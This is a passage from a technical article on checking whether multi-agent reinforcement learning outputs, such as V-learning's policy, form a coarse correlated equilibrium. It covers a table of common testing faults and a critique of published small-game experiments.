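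Testing a policy against one strong opponent isn't a substitute for training a deviator. Timbers and colleagues also tested a standard reinforcement learning agent in Leduc poker. It lost 0.72 per game to a strong player that wasn't trained to exploit it, but an average of 2.23 to a deviator that was.

The best deviation from V-learning's output policy may depend on the history, which makes it harder to find. In the earlier coin-flip game, a tester who trained only deviators that ignore the history would report a gap of zero, although the true gap is 1/4.

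Remembering the full history quickly becomes impractical. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, there are 10^18 possible histories of states and the player's own actions by the last step. A neural network with memory can summarise them, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best deviation.

A Markov output policy avoids this problem. In a game of the same size, value iteration with an estimated model comes within 0.1 of the best deviation's value after about ten million episodes per player, ignoring constants and logarithms. If this method finds no gain, its guarantee also limits the size of any gain it could have missed.

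### Faults in the program or the test

Several mistakes can produce a gap in a run that should have succeeded, or hide one:

| Fault | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the last policies instead of the output policy | The last policies may be far from an equilibrium even after a good run | The measured gap jumps between nearby training episodes |
| Rewards above 1 | Losses become negative, and caps cut off values that players can really earn | Losses below 0, or returns above H |
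| Rewards scaled to add up to 1 per episode, with the usual bonus | The bonus is H times too large for the rewards | Estimates stay at their caps far longer than expected |
| Bonus too small | Estimates fall below what a deviator can earn, and players stop exploring too early | A deviator, or the output policy itself, earns clearly more than the average estimate |
| Players draw different seeds | Players combine policies that they never used together | Their logs show different past visits for the same step |
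| The deviator sees the seed | It can respond to what the others are about to do | A gap appears in a plan that is known to be a CCE |

The last two faults are easy to recognise in Hawk-Dove. Under the earlier plan with three equally likely joint actions, drawing actions separately lowers each player's return from 10/3 to 28/9 and creates a gap of 2/9. Detecting this drop from the returns takes about 5,500 rounds by Hoeffding's inequality. Looking for rounds in which both players fight is quicker. These never occur with a shared seed, but without one they make up a ninth of rounds and the chance of seeing none in 40 rounds is below 1%.

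If a deviator sees the seed, it can fight whenever the other player is about to give way, and give way otherwise. It then earns 11/3 on average, and the test gives a gap of 1/3 even though the plan's true gap is zero.

A two-player zero-sum game is a poor choice for checking that the players share a seed, because separate draws do little harm there. A program could pass every test on such games and still fail on a general-sum one.

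### Published experiments

The 2021 papers by Jin and colleagues and by Mao and Başar contain proofs but no simulations. Later experiments with related algorithms used very small games.

Yorulmaz and Basar measured the CCE gap of their fast-converging method in nine two-player games with random rewards, each with two states, two actions per player and two steps. The gap fell in all nine, at a rate they describe as matching the log T/T in their theorem. Games this small allow an exact check of every deviation, because from a fixed starting state a deviator has only eight deterministic plans based on the states it sees, or 32 if it can also use the other player's first action.

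These games leave out much of what makes stochastic games difficult. The state stays the same with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2, whatever the players do. Their actions therefore affect only the current reward, and playing a CCE of the one-shot game at each state gives a CCE of the whole game. The players also received exact feedback, so they didn't have to explore. With its published constants, the theorem's bound falls below 2, the largest possible gap, only after about 5.7 million updates, so it gives little information at this scale.

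*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* tests its version of V-learning on a game between two fishermen, again with two states, two actions and two steps. Each fisherman uses many nets or few. Here actions do affect the state. If fish are plentiful, they remain plentiful with probability 1 when both fishermen use few nets and 1/5 when both use many. When fish are scarce, each fisherman pays an extra cost of 1.

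The fishermen's returns settled at about 19.2 to 19.5 each, higher than those of two independent Q-learners. But these are returns from training, and the paper notes that its theorem covers only the output policy. It doesn't report a CCE gap for the training policies or the output policy. High returns don't show that a policy is an equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, for example, two players who always give way earn more than they would under the equilibrium plan, yet either could gain by fighting.

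The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a two-step episode can return at most 2, and the algorithm caps its estimates there. The experiment has returns above 19, so the game's rewards are roughly ten times too large, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention rescaling them for learning. Without rescaling, the caps would cut off most of each state's value.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* measures distance from a CCE (CCEDist) in larger one-shot games. Its biggest Blotto game has five players with 28 actions each, or 17 million joint actions. Payoffs are between −1 and 1. In the two largest games, a method that estimated best responses from samples reduced CCEDist to 0.3 or less. After six hours, a standard method that calculated best responses exactly was more than three times as far from equilibrium. But these games have no states,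 and the players knew the payoffs.

The tests on stochastic games have at most three players, in the public-goods game of Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, so none tests V-learning with many players, where its advantage should be largest. A small test would take little computation. For a game the size of the nine random ones, V-learning's formula gives 12,800 episodes for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding players with two actions each doesn't change the formula, so a researcher could add them one at a time and measure the gap after the same number of episodes.
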